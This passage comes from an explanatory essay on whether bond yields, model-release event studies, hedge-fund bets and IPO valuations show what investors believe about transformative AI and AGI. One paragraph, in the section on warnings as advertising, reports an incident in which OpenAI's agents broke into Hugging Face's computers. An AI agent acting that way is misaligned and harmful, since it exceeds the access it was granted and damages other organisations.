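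Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect transformative AI, but hardly any evidence against a modest chance of it. The effective altruist case for preparing needs only a modest chance, so it can hold even when rates are low. Short timelines are harder to reconcile with low rates. Chow and colleagues calculated that a 50% chance of arrival within five years, with the same yearly chance after that, should add 13 percentage points to the 30-year rate. A 50% chance within ten years should add 6.5 points. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts at the time, which imply roughly a 63% chance within 30 years, would add about three points, but a 10% chance by 2043 would add only half a point.

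### Real rates in 2022 and today

The US 30-year real interest rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years, and not especially likely even within 30 to 50.

The rate has since doubled. On 23 November 2026 it was 3.19%, and the ten-year rate was 2.78%, according to the German-language article *US-Anleihen* (2026). Four days earlier, the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real rate of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

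Several things other than AI have contributed to the rise since 2022. If AI were the only cause, the arithmetic of the example would mean that investors had gone from ruling out transformative AI to giving it a 38% chance. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, explains that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases had pushed the 30-year rate down to −0.6% by the end of 2021, and that the rate rose sharply when the purchases ended. He attributes the more recent rise to fears of inflation and a large amount of new government debt.

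AI is probably part of the explanation, but through corporate borrowing rather than the mechanism in the savings argument. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, against $108 billion in all of 2025. They are competing with governments for the same savings. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, had expected something like this, arguing in a newspaper column that AGI could plausibly raise investment by 5% or more of US GDP. The companies' borrowing pushes rates up even if no saver expects anything unusual. It reflects the expectations of a handful of technology companies, so it is weak evidence of what other investors expect.

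One also cannot infer a probability from the level of the rate alone. The version of the formula that Chow and colleagues used predicts a rate of 2.8% with no chance of AI, yet the actual rate was 1.6%. They put this down to the simplicity of their model, which leaves out precautionary saving, for example. They claim only that a jump of 6 or 13 percentage points would be unmistakable, and no jump close to that size has happened.

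Halperin still held this view in March 2026, when the 30-year rate was 2.75%. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he called the argument a "simple gut check" that rules out only the most extreme scenarios over a short horizon. Growth of 5% a year would be astounding, he said, but hard to detect in interest rates. So a boom bigger than that of the late 1990s could be coming without showing up clearly in bond prices.

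### Would investors know?

The argument also depends on the efficient-market hypothesis, under which prices can be wrong as long as nobody can reliably tell whether they are too high or too low. Chow and colleagues estimate that if bonds were badly mispriced with respect to AI, traders could make about $1 trillion from US government bonds alone, and they doubt that skilled traders would pass up that profit.

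They give two examples of investors working something out before the public knew. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before anyone announced it. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen 461% after the first hydrogen bomb tests, and correctly concluded that the bomb used lithium, a fact that was still secret.

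But in both cases some people already knew the answer, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. There is also little evidence on how well investors forecast anything 30 years ahead, and Chow and colleagues themselves wanted more research on that.

A second difficulty is what economists call the joint hypothesis problem. Anyone who uses prices to test what investors believe is also testing the formula that links beliefs to prices. Low interest rates could mean that investors don't expect transformative AI, or that they do expect it but this doesn't raise rates as the formula predicts. One way to find out is to look at how bond prices change when investors get news about AI.

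### What happened to yields when new models came out

A bond's yield is the return it offers at its current price, so yields fall when investors bid prices up. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined yields on US government bonds around the releases of major models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The paper's July 2026 version covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT's in November 2022 to GPT-5.2's in December 2025.

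Under the formula, yields would have risen if new models had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. Instead, yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and the fall lasted for about six weeks after the release. Much of it came in the 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outside testers often get a model early, which could help explain the timing, but the early fall also makes it harder to rule out other causes.

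Some releases are disappointing, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted them by whether the median Metaculus forecast date for the first general AI system moved closer or further away. Yields fell substantially around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, and showed no reliable change around the 13 where it moved further away.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and investors had plenty of other news in those three years. To see how often chance would produce such falls, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. They also shifted the whole yield series backwards and forwards in time, to allow for companies timing their releases in response to one another. The table gives the chance of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect, after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

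| Test | All releases, 15 trading days either side | All releases, 30 days | Good-news releases, 15 days | Good-news releases, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |

The evidence is fairly good for the shorter window and much weaker for the longer one. The falls around good-news releases don't depend on any single release, though they stop being statistically significant if certain groups of two or three releases are left out. At longer maturities, the falls also remain after adjusting for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the general tone of the news.

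Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved unusually much around the same releases, which casts some doubt on the bond result. It would be strange if news about AI changed the price of government debt but not the share price of the company that makes the chips. Share prices depend on more things than bond prices do, so opposite effects may have cancelled out, but the difference still needs an explanation.

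In 2025, Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen writes, ran a post with the same title as Andrews and Farboodi's paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The post responded to an earlier version of the paper and answered the question with a flat "No." Andrews and Farboodi now suggest that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since AI news moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. Both views could be right, because bond investors may think AI matters a great deal without expecting it to make most people much richer.

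### Why good news about AI might lower yields

By the standard formula, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. The implied changes are implausibly large. Each release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, which adds up to 1.47 points over 30 releases, or most of the economy's normal growth.

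Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by a total of 2.93 percentage points. It must then have been at least 2.93% before ChatGPT came out, which amounts to a 59% chance over 30 years. Bond investors can hardly have believed that in 2022, when the 30-year real rate was below 2%. The totals may be misleading, because news between releases may have shifted beliefs back, but Andrews and Farboodi also find them surprisingly large.

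A smaller chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds would be equally useless after extinction, so a change in that risk shouldn't affect their relative price, but that price changed for bonds with maturities of about nine years or more.

Other economists have proposed reasons why yields could fall even if investors expect faster growth. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, argues that if the gains from AI go mainly to people who own shares, those who rely on wages may expect to become poorer and will want safe savings. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the return on safe lending falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The economist Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result because rich people save a larger share of their wealth,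 so if AI makes them richer, there are more savings to invest.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated the point about inequality and thought people overrated it. They argued that the rich have most of the money, so their wish to spend now should largely determine interest rates, and that the economy couldn't grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The first argument assumes that the rich set the price of safe bonds, which Maresca disputes. The second is weaker against Maresca's model, which requires growth of only 11%.

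But Maresca (2025) has also written a model in which interest rates rise. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* assumes that the people who are richest when AI arrives will control most of the AI labour that replaces human workers. People then compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year rates reach between 10% and 16%. Because small changes in assumptions can turn a steep rise into a fall, economists can't infer much about AI from bond yields until they settle which model is right.

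*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) offers a different explanation. It argues that faster growth makes US government debt safer because tax revenue rises with the economy, while most spending doesn't. According to the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower over the next decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, so good news about AI should make investors more willing to hold the debt.

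They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more. It is less clear how far this would lower yields, since they give 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. They also point out that Congress could use the windfall for tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s.

Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this mechanism. The cost of insuring against a US government default barely changed around most releases, and yields on company bonds also fell around the good-news ones. But their insurance data covered only five-year contracts. The investment firm PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from a smaller "term premium", the extra return investors want for tying up their money for a long time. That estimate is consistent with safer debt, and it implies that at most about half of the fall reflects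 lower expected interest rates.

The formula also treats growth as more of the same things. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Decker objects that growth can also mean better things. If AI leads to a treatment for ageing in 2045, a dollar may be worth more then than it is today, so people should save for it. That saving could lower rates before AGI arrives.

None of these theories explains why yields fell on good news but didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't very bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, the probability rose slightly on average even around the 13 disappointing releases.

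### The opposite result for open-weight models

Nearly all of these releases were closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, are free for anyone to download and modify. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open releases. 30-year yields fell by a total of 13 to 18 basis points in the 15 trading days before and after a closed release, and rose by 11 to 15 around an open one. The effect was close to zero when the two kinds were pooled.

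The technology is much the same in both, so progress towards AGI probably didn't cause the difference. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought Metaculus's date for AGI closer and those that pushed it back, contrary to what Andrews and Farboodi found in their sample. Björkegren suggests that open models may let many more firms invest in AI, and they would have to borrow to do it. Investors may also expect the gains from open models to spread more widely, and by Maresca's reasoning fewer worried workers would then buy safe bonds.

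The rise around open releases is the less certain half of the result, because in some tests Björkegren couldn't distinguish it from the general trend in yields. The gap between open and closed releases held up better. Still, his findings are a reason not to treat bond yields as a forecast of AGI, since yields may depend more on who is likely to profit from AI than on how capable it is.

Companies' spending plans suggest much more confidence in AI than bond prices do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in capital in 2025 and were expected to invest about twice that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. The spending therefore implies that the firms expect very high growth, though with a lot of uncertainty. The spending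 is good evidence of what a few well-informed companies believe, but those companies also make money by persuading others of the same view.

### Cowen's challenge to people who fear AI

Cowen thinks people who say AI may kill everyone should bet against the stock market, and that their failure to do so shows they don't quite believe it. In August 2026 he replied to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy enormously but saw a real risk that it would kill everyone. Chivers thought betting against shares would probably lose money, and that if AI did kill everyone, he would not be alive to collect any winnings.

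Cowen answered in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that Chivers could own shares and still buy "out of the money" put options. A put option is the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Cowen suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these options as insurance. He argued that most disasters would have frightening early stages, when the options would pay out well before everyone died.

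Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that people worried about AI mostly do bet on their beliefs, and that those beliefs imply buying shares. They advised him to buy Nvidia, and some recommended options that pay off if the market rises quickly. They expect AI to become extremely powerful and see some chance that this ends in extinction, but the first belief matters much more to an investor than the second. The opposite view, in financial terms, is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admitted it is a little embarrassing that the worriers' bets look so much like the optimists'.

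Whether the puts are worth buying depends on how soon someone expects disaster. Suppose $10,000 of puts a year would pay $200,000 in a crash. They break even if the chance of a crash is 5% a year. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over 20 years, and thinks a crash would come first in half of those cases, should add only a quarter of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a crash, which is worth $500 a year. On the same assumption, someone who sees a 50% chance within five years should add five points, which is worth $10,000 a year, the full cost of the puts.

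Cowen's challenge is therefore a good one for people who expect a catastrophe soon and with some warning. Most people in this debate are less pessimistic, and not buying puts shows very little about their sincerity. Cowen does have one strong point that applies more widely, which is that money would be very useful early in a crisis, particularly to people who wanted to spend it on making AI safer.

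Chow and colleagues had already suggested betting against long-term government bonds, which fits these beliefs better. If their formula is right, this bet pays off whether investors come to expect a boom or a catastrophe. They estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the price of a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds by about 60%. By the same rule, the actual rise of 1.6 points since the end of 2022 implies a fall of about 30%, so the bet would have made money before holding costs. But if Richter is right about inflation and government debt, it would have paid off mostly for reasons unrelated to AGI.

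### Aschenbrenner's fund

A bet can also nearly ruin an investor who may yet turn out to be right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Chow and colleagues thanked for his comments on their post, wrote a widely read essay about the future of AI. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, he then used it as the investment thesis for Situational Awareness, a hedge fund he launched in 2024.

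Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund made specific bets about the AI industry. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) lists the fund's holdings at the end of March, including put options on $8.46 billion of shares, mostly in AI chip companies, and stakes in bitcoin miners that were switching to hosting AI. The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses* reports that the fund gained 439% between January and June, helped by money borrowed from several large banks and brokers.

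In July, chip shares fell around the world and the fund lost 67% of its value. Sen and Saini (2026) report that it sold most of its shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, and paid off its borrowing. The March puts should have gained from a fall in chip shares, so by July the fund had either changed its positions or lost far more on its other holdings. Aschenbrenner told his investors, "We came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us." The fund was still up 80% for the year, and he remained very optimistic about its holdings.

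An investor who borrows can be right about the future and still lose money. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares. If the shares fall by 20%, they are worth $240 and the fund has $40 left after subtracting its debt. To get back to three dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, it has to sell half the shares and repay $120 of the loan. If the shares then recover completely, the remaining $120 of shares becomes $150 and the fund has $70 after subtracting the rest of its debt. An investor who hadn't borrowed would have lost nothing. By mid-August, shares in general were at record highs, according to Reuters, but Aschenbrenner's fund had already sold most of what it owned.

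A trader who bets against 30-year bonds might have to wait years for other investors to agree, and could run out of money first. This weakens the argument that skilled traders would quickly correct bond prices that failed to reflect AI's likely effects. Chow and colleagues recognised the risk but still thought traders were unlikely to leave so large an opportunity unused.

Forced sales also make share prices harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that Jane Street, one of the world's biggest trading firms, lost about $15 billion in July as the fund's troubles pulled down other prices. That month's fall in AI shares was partly due to one fund's forced sales, so it did not reflect only investors' views on AGI.

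## The argument that talk of AGI props up valuations before a listing

Aschenbrenner's investors chose to bet on AGI. When a very large company lists its shares, index funds and many pension funds buy them, so people who never chose that bet also take it on. Some critics think AI companies have talked about AGI partly to get a higher price from those buyers. Walsh and Marcus made this complaint briefly in September, and others have developed it further.

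### How the argument works

The argument has four steps:

1. The leading AI companies need far more money than their profits can supply. OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to figures cited in the Los Angeles Times' *How the coming AI-related IPOs could puncture the AI bubble*.
2. A story about AGI makes enormous future profits thinkable, so it can justify a price that today's earnings can't.
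3. The story is vague about what AGI is and when it will come, so no result refutes it.
4. Early investors can therefore sell to the public before anyone finds out whether the story was true.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second step could matter. Suppose a company would be worth $100 billion as an ordinary software business and $10 trillion if it built AGI. An investor who thinks AGI has a 5% chance should value the company at $595 billion, and one who thinks it has a 10% chance should value it at $1.09 trillion. Each extra percentage point adds $99 billion. Executives could therefore nearly double the valuation by moving investors from 5% to 10%, without convincing anyone that AGI is coming.

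Belsunces Gonçalves's theory of "deep hype" supports the third step. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which is short-lived, from deep hype, which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future date and is therefore nearly impossible to check now. Broad promises also survive disappointment better than narrow ones, because promoters can reinterpret them. Brockman's description of AGI as "this blurry thing" leaves room for such reinterpretation. But the paper is a theoretical analysis of industry leaders' statements, and it doesn't measure whether those statements changed anyone's investments.

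There is little direct evidence that talk of AGI raises valuations. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first day of trading after Huang's post in September, and they had fallen 0.3% after he made a similar claim in March, Roytburg reports. Shares in companies that depend heavily on OpenAI did better, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, noted that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year. Investors may therefore have cared more about the model than about the word "AGI". But two days of trading are too few to settle the question, and talk of AGI may have had most of its effect earlier, in private funding rounds.

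The fourth step is more complicated than it sounds. In an IPO, a company can sell new shares and keep the money, or existing shareholders can sell theirs. The economist Jared Bernstein and a co-author explain on the blog econjared that "lock-up" agreements typically stop employees and early investors from selling for six months after the offering. Investors therefore have to keep believing the story through one or two quarterly reports before most insiders can sell.

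### Deception, selection or demand

People who accept these four steps can still disagree about what the executives believe. There are three main versions:

- Deception: executives know or suspect that AGI isn't close, and say that it is in order to raise money.
- Selection: executives mean what they say, but people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start these companies, raise huge sums and attract attention.
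- Demand: investors want a story about changing the world, so executives tell one whether or not they believe it.

Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, makes the clearest accusation of deception. In *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype*, McNamee (2026) says AI companies talked about existential risk "to create the impression that AI was inevitable" and to escape responsibility for the harm they cause. He describes Anthropic's IPO as a chance for existing investors to cash out. But he offers no internal documents or testimony about anyone's intentions. He infers the motive from the results, which he considers poor, and part of his case that they are poor is doubtful. He says no business customers seem to pay more for AI than it costs to provide, whereas Wiblin estimated that Anthropic sold its answers for more than twice what they cost to produce.

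Marcus has come close to the same accusation. After the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, he called Altman's talk of imminent AGI an "act" in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*. His more recent argument that investors have been overpaying for the companies does not depend on whether Altman is sincere. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, written in October, Marcus (2026) points to price wars with Chinese companies, doubts about OpenAI's revenue projections, a copyright ruling against AI developers and legal liability from badly controlled AI agents.

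Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, thinks the rush to list suggests that insiders sense AI is near its peak. His main reason is that sellers choose when to list and pay for the publicity, which is why the investor Benjamin Graham advised "a special degree of sales resistance" towards new shares. Warren Buffett said in 2019 that he didn't think his company had bought a new issue in 54 years. This is a sensible reason to be wary of IPOs in general, but it applied just as much to Amazon's, which made patient buyers rich, so it can't show that AI insiders know something bad.

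Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter about AI, holds the selection version of the argument. In *The AI Industry Is Running Out of Time*, published in June, he says Silicon Valley is enough of an echo chamber that its belief in superintelligence by 2027 is genuine. He is still angry that the companies are passing their risks to everyone else. Insiders can get rich by selling even if AI doesn't work, whereas the public gains only if it does. He thinks the companies are hurrying because the story that AGI is nearly here "has a fleeting shelf life".

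Belsunces Gonçalves's account is closest to the demand version, though the paper also describes hype as a deliberate strategy. Venture capital funds look for companies that might grow explosively, so a founder who promises a modest, profitable product is of little use to them. Writing about gene therapy and other biotechnology in *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argued more generally that promises matter most when a technology hasn't yet proved useful but investment has to continue. This is true of technologies that later succeed as well as those that fail, so it explains why AI companies make large promises but doesn't show whether those promises are false.

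Investors may also buy shares without believing the AGI story themselves, as long as they think somebody else will believe it for a while longer. Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management lists "bubble beliefs" among his four signs of a bubble, meaning that investors admit prices are too high but expect them to rise further. The other signs are extreme overvaluation, a surge of new shares and a flood of new investors, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*.

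The selection version fits the public evidence better than the other two. It doesn't require thousands of employees to have kept a secret, and it explains why people who seem sincere keep saying things that suit their companies. It is also the least damning version, because it doesn't imply that anyone is lying.

### Bubble warnings that don't mention AGI

Critics of AI valuations often cite Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, and Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America. Romero credits Hartnett with the "cynical view" that the IPOs let early investors hand their risk to the public, and quotes Dalio's remark that "the pricking is the converting of wealth into money". In others' accounts, neither man was warning about insiders exploiting a story.

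Dalio was describing how bubbles end. A company can raise $50 million by selling 5% of its shares, which values the whole company at $1 billion, although nobody has paid that much or necessarily would. People then borrow against their paper wealth. Fortune (2026) reports that the bubble bursts when investors have to sell to pay debts or taxes and discover there isn't enough money to buy everything at the old price. Dalio told Bloomberg that AI was following this path "even though it is a wonderful technology", according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

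One of Dalio's anecdotes bears on executives' sincerity. According to Lichtenberg, a friend who runs an AI company told Dalio he was raising hundreds of millions of dollars because he expected a downturn and wanted to buy struggling competitors. The friend apparently didn't expect the prices his investors were paying to last, though he may still have believed in AGI.

In May, Hartnett warned about market concentration. Technology companies already made up more than 44% of the S&P 500, and he thought the listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and perhaps Anthropic could push that above the 48% peak of earlier bubbles, according to the Miami Herald's *BofA raises red flag on SpaceX, OpenAI IPOs* (2026). He said that rising bond yields, not IPOs, had usually ended past bubbles. His own examples of giant listings are also mixed. 段's *美銀警告AI與超大型IPO恐吹出泡沫* reports that markets hardly reacted to Facebook's or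 Saudi Aramco's IPO but were weaker 9 to 12 months after those of Visa and the insurer AIA. Visa listed in March 2008, just before the worst of the financial crisis, so its IPO is poor evidence that listings bring markets down.

Gary Gensler, who headed the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2021 to 2025, said in November that AI was "already a bubble". He expects a recession before November 2028, as bad as the one after the dot-com crash but milder than the one in 2008. He argues that investors have paid for infrastructure before the revenue exists, and he expects the first bankruptcies among heavily indebted companies that rent out computing power, according to CryptoPotato's *Former SEC Chair Warns When the AI Boom Will Cause a Recession*. His forecast does not depend on executives having exaggerated anything. Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, replied that if everyone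 is convinced AI is a bubble, "it probably isn't". But Lamont's "bubble beliefs" suggest that people can be convinced there is a bubble and still keep buying.

### The dot-com and railway booms

The dot-com boom of the late 1990s is the usual comparison. More than 480 companies went public in the United States in 1999, the Los Angeles Times reports. About 289 were internet companies, and three quarters of those were losing money. By Hiltzik's figures, about half of that year's new listings were bankrupt by 2001, and another 20% were later acquired for less than their IPO price. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost around 60% in a year, according to wallstreet-online's *Warum SpaceX, OpenAI & Co. jetzt zum Problem für Aktien werden*. Shares in profitable companies also fell. Those of Cisco, a network equipment maker that was briefly the world's most valuable company, lost 86% in two years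 and took 25 years to recover, Mint reports.

Bernstein and his co-author find that technology investment has reached nearly 5% of US GDP, more than at the dot-com peak. But the past five years have seen only about half as many IPOs as the period from 1995 to 2000, and the average IPO has been about twice as large. The typical danger is therefore now a giant company priced on overly optimistic assumptions, rather than a small one with no business model. They also cite research that partly attributes the dot-com crash to expiring lock-ups, which let many insiders sell at once.

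The railway boom of the 1800s followed a similar course. It was described in a discussion with Bernstein on Connecticut Public (2025) as a huge investment bubble that burst and did great economic damage, after which the railways transformed the countries that had built them.

Many buyers of railway and internet shares lost their money even though the promoters were broadly right about the technology. So these booms support the warning that ordinary investors may lose money on the AI listings, but they are poor evidence that talk about AGI is false.

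### Old beliefs and real revenue

Many of the people now accused of exaggeration held their beliefs before there was much money in them. Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 with general intelligence as the goal, when most researchers thought the subject faintly embarrassing, and OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. This is strong evidence against the idea that they made up the goal to sell shares, but it is consistent with the selection version of the argument, which predicts that early believers would end up in charge. It also doesn't show that they are sincere about dates. Someone can believe that AGI will come eventually and still say "three years" instead of "ten" when raising money.

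Some of the predicted dates are easy to check. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei said AGI could come "as early as 2026", and that many researchers saw such claims as marketing. In January 2025 he forecast that AI would outdo almost everyone within two to three years. That forecast can be checked by early 2028, when many of the shares sold in Anthropic's IPO will still belong to their original buyers. Someone trying to deceive investors would more naturally choose a vague threshold like Brockman's. The third step of the argument therefore applies much better to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

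Altman dismissed AGI as a marketing term when a listing was in prospect and investors were supposedly eager for the AGI story, which is some evidence against the demand version. But he also said in the same conversation that AGI was "sort of" here, so he did not abandon the story entirely.

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, 103% more than a year earlier, according to the German-language article *KI-Aktien unter Blasenverdacht*. Revenue on that scale shows that investors are buying more than a story. It is weaker evidence that the prices are right, because much of it comes from other AI companies' spending. Marcus (2026) argues in *Game over, man* that a company can't go on selling chips forever to customers who don't profit from them. CoreWeave, one of those customers, increased its quarterly revenue by 168% to nearly $3.7 billion, but its loss grew from $110 million to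 $709 million. It remains unclear whether end customers gain enough from AI to pay for all this, and the evidence from workplaces was mixed.

### When warnings count as advertising

Executives have also warned that their products might cause a catastrophe, and several have supported a slowdown. Companies don't usually advertise this way, because warning that a product is dangerous would normally reduce its sales.

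McNamee and others answer that warning of danger is also a way to advertise power, since a product capable of ending civilisation would surely be capable of routine business tasks such as accounting. Some academic work supports the idea that frightening stories attract attention. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) asks why pessimistic stories about AI "performed so well" in the media, and connects the popularity of such visions with how research gets its direction and funding. Audétat was writing before ChatGPT, so today's companies did not invent the pattern.

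This answer can be made to fit almost anything an executive says. If Altman says AGI is near, its supporters can say he is selling. If he says AGI is dangerous, they can say he is selling its power. When he sounded more cautious after GPT-5, Marcus took it as retreat by a man whose act had failed. If confidence, fear and caution all count as evidence of salesmanship, no result can refute the theory, which is the same flaw its supporters find in AGI talk.

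One way to test this is to ask how much a statement could harm whoever makes it. Talk of extinction some years from now does a company little harm and may make its products seem impressive. Admitting that its agents recently broke into another company's computers, by contrast, invites lawsuits and frightens customers. Marcus himself counts such incidents among the reasons AI companies are worth less than they hope. OpenAI's disclosure in July about the Hugging Face break-in is therefore hard to explain as advertising, although the company may have expected the story to come out anyway.

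Calls for a slowdown fall in between. If every company had to slow down, the leaders would spend less on training and face less pressure from rivals, so an executive could support the idea out of self-interest. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers, so its sincerity would be much easier to believe. Resigning can also involve sacrifice, as it did for Coxon, who had nothing left at Anthropic to promote.

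### Motives, bubbles and real AGI

None of this shows whether AGI has arrived or is close. A motive to exaggerate makes a statement less informative, but doesn't make it false. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a company has built AGI. If its president would announce it 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it wasn't, the announcement should raise your estimate only to about 33%. If a disinterested expert would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the expert's statement should raise your estimate to about 79%. The president's motive makes the announcement very weak evidence, but gives no reason to lower your estimate below 30%.

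The same discount applies to critics who have built their reputations on saying that AI will disappoint. Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. To his credit, he admits in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that the high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

AGI could also be real while AI shares are badly overpriced, because a share price depends on a company's profits, not on all the value it creates. Suppose AGI added $10 trillion a year to the world's output and AI companies kept 1% of that, or $100 billion, as profit. At 20 times yearly profits, the companies would together be worth $2 trillion. Investors who had paid $4 trillion because they expected the companies to keep 2% would lose half their money.

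Halperin has pointed out that competition could easily have this effect. Marcus has long argued that companies using similar methods and data will struggle to keep a lead, which forces prices down. This is his best argument for a bubble, and it doesn't depend on his low opinion of language models. It might apply even more strongly if several companies built AGI in the same year.

### What each version predicts

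The three versions do make some different predictions.

| Version | Filings | Insider sales | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Internal forecasts contradict public ones | Leaders sell as much as they can, as early as they can | AGI talk lifts prices until the accounts become public |
| Selection | Spending plans make sense only if the public forecasts are right | Leaders keep most of their shares | Prices follow progress and profits |
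| Demand | The story changes with what buyers want to hear | Venture funds sell, whatever the founders do | AGI talk lifts prices until investors tire of it |

Cautious wording in a prospectus would not distinguish them, because lawyers remove bold claims from any document that investors can sue over. Internal forecasts would be much better evidence, and lawsuits sometimes make them public. Filings can also undermine a company's story before it sells shares to the public. WeWork, the office-sharing company to which Marcus compares OpenAI, withdrew its IPO in 2019 after investors read its prospectus.

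That possibility is a problem for the deception version of the argument. Marketstack's *Exit liquidity or war chest?*, from an anonymous financial newsletter, argues that insiders who knew the numbers were terrible would sell quietly in private markets instead of opening the company's books. Anthropic's employees had already been able to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares privately in February. The objection has some force, but private buyers probably couldn't absorb hundreds of billions of dollars of shares. The investment adviser Cambridge Associates says these IPOs are partly meant to let shareholders sell.

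Marketstack proposes judging insiders by how much they sell compared with how much they keep. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, shows why it matters who is selling. Its IPO was designed to raise about $75 billion for the company itself, and Musk agreed not to sell for 366 days. Other insiders could sell up to 93% of their restricted shares much sooner: 20% after the first quarterly results, 10% more if the price rose enough, 7% on each of five later dates, and 28% after the second results. These terms seem to suggest that Musk believes what he says about the company and that its other backers want the option to sell.

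Sales by Anthropic's founders will be harder to interpret, because the founders have promised to give away most of their wealth and will have to sell shares at some point to do so. Venture funds also have to return money to their investors sooner or later. If a chief executive sold most of their stake soon after the lock-up ended and didn't give the money away, that would be much stronger evidence of doubt.

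A crash would fit all three versions, and prices also fall for unrelated reasons. When Marcus suggested on 16 November that the bubble had popped, he cited Huang's resignation from Nvidia and the midterm elections as well as the companies' weak finances. Anthropic still completed its IPO that week, at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026). A more useful test is how shares respond to declarations of AGI that come without a new product or new results. If they don't rise, the deception and demand versions are much weaker, at least for companies that have already listed. Huang's declaration to Fridman in March was close to such a case, and Nvidia's shares slipped.

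## Evidence from prospectuses, contracts and the first listings

From 2019 until April 2026, a declaration that AGI had arrived could have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology under the companies' contract. That contract is the best-known case in which the term "AGI" had financial consequences. Prospectuses, purchase agreements and share sales are also useful evidence, because a company can lose money or a lawsuit over what it signs.

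### When "AGI" was a contract term

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's rights would lapse. Willison (2026) traces the wording since then in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

OpenAI's charter had already defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but that definition is far too loose to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

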